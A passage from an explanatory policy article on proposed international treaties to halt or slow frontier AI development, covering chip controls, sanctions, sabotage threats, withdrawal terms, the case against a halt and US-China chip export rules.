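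Denying chips is the strongest of these measures, because so few companies can make them. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control nearly the whole supply. Including Taiwan would be awkward, since Beijing does not accept that it is a state, but diplomats have solved this before by letting Taiwan take part in a Pacific tuna commission as a "fishing entity". Losing access to new chips would do little to a country that already had many, however, so MIRI's team considers it vital that every such country join.

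Its own historical examples give mixed support. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and now has nuclear weapons, even though some of the harshest sanctions ever imposed made it poor. Sanctions would probably work better on a country that wants AI mostly for its economy, such as the United Arab Emirates, than on one that wants it for survival.

It could also be hard to stop member states from using import bans to protect their own companies. If a state called a foreign competitor unsafe, the competitor's government would have good reason to suspect this motive. A trade panel with access to the safety evidence could hear that government's complaint, but the evidence might include the secrets that a halt is meant to contain.

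### Sabotage, force and mutual threats

If sanctions fail, the MIRI draft allows members to interfere with a project's computers, and then to seize or disable its hardware. They could do this to both members and non-parties. In extreme cases, they could destroy the project while limiting harm to others.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that threats of this kind might restrain the great powers without a treaty. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Plan A's deal includes a similar threat, since each government could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapsed. In the formula, the threat raises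 S and lowers G, because a state gains nothing from a sabotaged project.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several respects. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a training run looks similar whether it will produce a slightly better chatbot or a dangerous system. Neither side knows where the other's limit lies, so one could cross it by accident. An attack may also come too late if the model's weights have already been moved or copied elsewhere. And a government that expects an attack has reason to hide its project, spread it over many sites or finish it faster.

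Military strikes may have delayed a bomb in both Iraq and Iran, but they also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a much larger secret enrichment programme that inspectors later missed. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Unlike China, Russia and the United States, neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

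A threat is more useful as part of an agreement than in place of one. Inspectors can show that a state is complying, which gives that state less reason to fear an attack and its rivals less reason to launch one. Even then, somebody has to decide that a violation is serious enough to act on. The website Algorism, in a critique of Plan A, calls the threat to compute the plan's most elegant idea. It also points out that in the plan's own appendix of possible disasters, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies and leaders explain away the warnings.

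### Leaving a halt, and ending it

Finke examined how earlier arms-control and environmental treaties end, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on biological weapons and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies when it would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Most arms-control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice.

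The proposals set very different terms for a state that wants to leave. Miotti asks for six months' notice. Finke recommends four, because a builder has completed a frontier data centre in about that time, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts one. Four months is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must help neutralise its large chip clusters. After leaving, the state would still face sabotage or seizure if it raced for superintelligence.

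Four months would be enough time to react to a departing state that still had to build large data centres, but one that already had them could break the limit within days of the inspectors leaving. MIRI's rule deals with this, but it restricts the right to withdraw so much that a great power might refuse to sign. For this reason, Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification, and would drop the exit clause only if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

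How a halt is meant to end may matter even more, because it determines which side has to persuade the other. In Finke's plan, a new organisation has five years to propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the halt by two years or end it. A fixed end date favours parties that want to resume development, because they only have to wait, and Finke concedes that companies would spend the last years preparing to move fast once the halt ends. In the MIRI draft, the halt continues until its conditions are met, which favours parties that want to prolong it, because development cannot resume until they are convinced.

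A test that both sides accept would avoid this, but nobody has a good one. Finke discusses requiring that expert attackers fail to make a model produce harmful answers. In one trial of such a defence, testers spent 3,000 hours and none got past it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Counting AI accidents during the halt would be easier, but a government that wanted the halt to continue could cause accidents, and safe use of current models is weak evidence that future models will be safe.

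Plan A treats delay as a danger. The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last treaty, New START, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. Astral Codex Ten concludes that a deal should achieve its aims within a decade or two, before it breaks down or ordinary hardware becomes good enough to cheat with.

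But a slowdown that lets computing power grow would make a breakdown worse. Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in the LessWrong review, calls this problem "dry tinder" and warns that if the deal collapsed after years of chip production, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had made the deal. The reviewer replies that safety depends more on what researchers have learned by then than on the speed of the race. If both are right, the value of the extra years depends on whether alignment research makes progress. The AI Futures Project's main alternative, Plan S, is a nearly complete pause with no set length. It would presumably let less computing power build up, but the reviewer expects it to be less stable politically because economies would grow more slowly.

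### The case against a halt

People who oppose a halt can accept that AI carries some risk of catastrophe. Their best argument is that advanced AI could save people who would otherwise die during the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to cut the chance of human extinction by 0.07 percentage points, which someone worried about extinction would think easy to achieve. The more powerful someone expects AI to be, the more deaths they should expect from a delay. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the same delay would lead to 300 million more deaths and would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 3.7 points.

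Advocates of a halt often expect AI to be extremely powerful, so they cannot dismiss the benefits that a halt would delay. Plan A acknowledges this drawback and tries to keep most of the benefits, including cures for cancer by 2035. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and that the risk of these accumulates during a halt. These comparisons ignore future generations, and counting them would greatly strengthen the case for avoiding extinction. They also assume that a halt would reduce the risk of extinction, which nobody has shown.

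Others object that a halt helps rivals. Finke cites an estimate that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, a lead it would give up under a halt. Astral Codex Ten openly counts this among China's reasons to agree, since a country that is losing a race gains from an enforced tie. An American violation would also be harder to hide than a Chinese one, because journalists, courts, opposition politicians and employees who can quit and speak out would subject it to much more scrutiny. Even if both governments cheated equally often, outsiders would probably catch the American one more often, so American sceptics have reason to demand far better inspections than their Chinese counterparts need.

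A halt would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who may use the best chips and which research is legal. The companies with licences would face fewer new competitors, and countries without a vote would depend on those governments and companies. Advocates of a halt reply that a race would concentrate power even more, but this argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is near.

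It is reasonable to doubt the danger. The argument for a long halt depends on three claims: superintelligence is possible and fairly near, developers will not learn to control it along the way, and a halt will give safety researchers time they can use. Someone who gives each claim an independent 50% chance would give the whole argument a 12.5% chance of being right. That would still justify cheap precautions, and perhaps expensive ones if the stakes are extinction, but a sceptic could prefer to spend the money on defences against hacking and disease, which would help whether or not the argument is right. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the whole plan hardly matters if AI brings only modest innovations in the 2040s.

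The last worry is that a halt would never end. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Engineers spent years designing quieter aircraft, but the ban still stood in 2025, when President Trump ordered its repeal. Officials get blamed for accidents they allow but rarely for inventions they prevent. But some halts are short. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and less than a year later they agreed on safety rules for resuming them. The pause covered only a narrow set of experiments, though, and the biologists could test the safety measures one at a time. An AI halt that lasts until superintelligence is proven safe may never end, because there may be no experiment that can prove it.

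Each of these objections applies more to some proposals than to others. A five-year cap addresses the fear that a halt would become permanent better than it addresses the fear of extinction. The conditional treaty would give up fewer benefits than a fixed cap, but it relies on tests that cannot yet certify safety. Plan A lets growth continue but would be more dangerous if the deal failed.

### What governments and companies want

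Neither the United States nor China, the two governments whose consent matters most, has offered to slow down. Trump was reluctant to restrict AI in September and has given no details of the guardrails he announced in November. China's published accounts of his meetings with Xi in those months mention no limit on development. Before the September meeting, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), from the American think tank Atlantic Council, advised against relying on the two leaders to do so, but also against ruling it out.

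Company leaders have been more willing to talk about slowing down. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Amodei's September plan for pacing the industry went further, though he still rejects a halt. Their position is consistent with the formula, since each would gain from a rule that bound everyone and lose by stopping alone, but executives who call for a slower pace while still competing invite suspicion. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster development, have dismissed the fear behind Plan A that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

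The firmest American policy towards China's AI is to restrict its access to chips. On 16 November, as Trump set out for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the rule took effect on 19 November and requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other restricted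 countries.

Officials will decide on licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for some American companies. The Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or trade blacklists on countries that tolerate evasion, much as MIRI's team would treat countries that don't join an agreement.

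The rule is a loose limit on dangerous training. A company with 750 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. The rule's record-keeping could be more useful to a future halt, because data centres abroad will have to know who owns their customers, and inspectors would need the same information. But the rule applies to only one side, which gives Chinese negotiators grounds to suspect that American proposals for tracking chips are meant to keep China behind. The Vanguard USA reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, so the department whose secretary speaks for the alert channel also shaped the restriction. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the improved relations.

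The United States could still bargain with its curbs on chip exports. China wants the chips, and the United States wants assurance about what China does with them. The United States could supply more chips to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, which would give China a reason to accept monitoring before either side believed in a halt. This exchange would also strengthen Chinese AI, so American opponents would insist that the inspections be effective.

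Plan A's reviewer thinks the obstacles to a deal on AI are not obviously greater than those of the late 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came only in 1963, 17 years after the proposal.

Trump and Xi's next chance to discuss any of this is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). Trump says that Xi plans to attend (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Patrick reported in July that the Americans had cut back the formal agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026)). The main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and the hosts have not invited South Africa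 or the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). Anything the summit produces on limiting AI is therefore more likely to come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi than from the full group.
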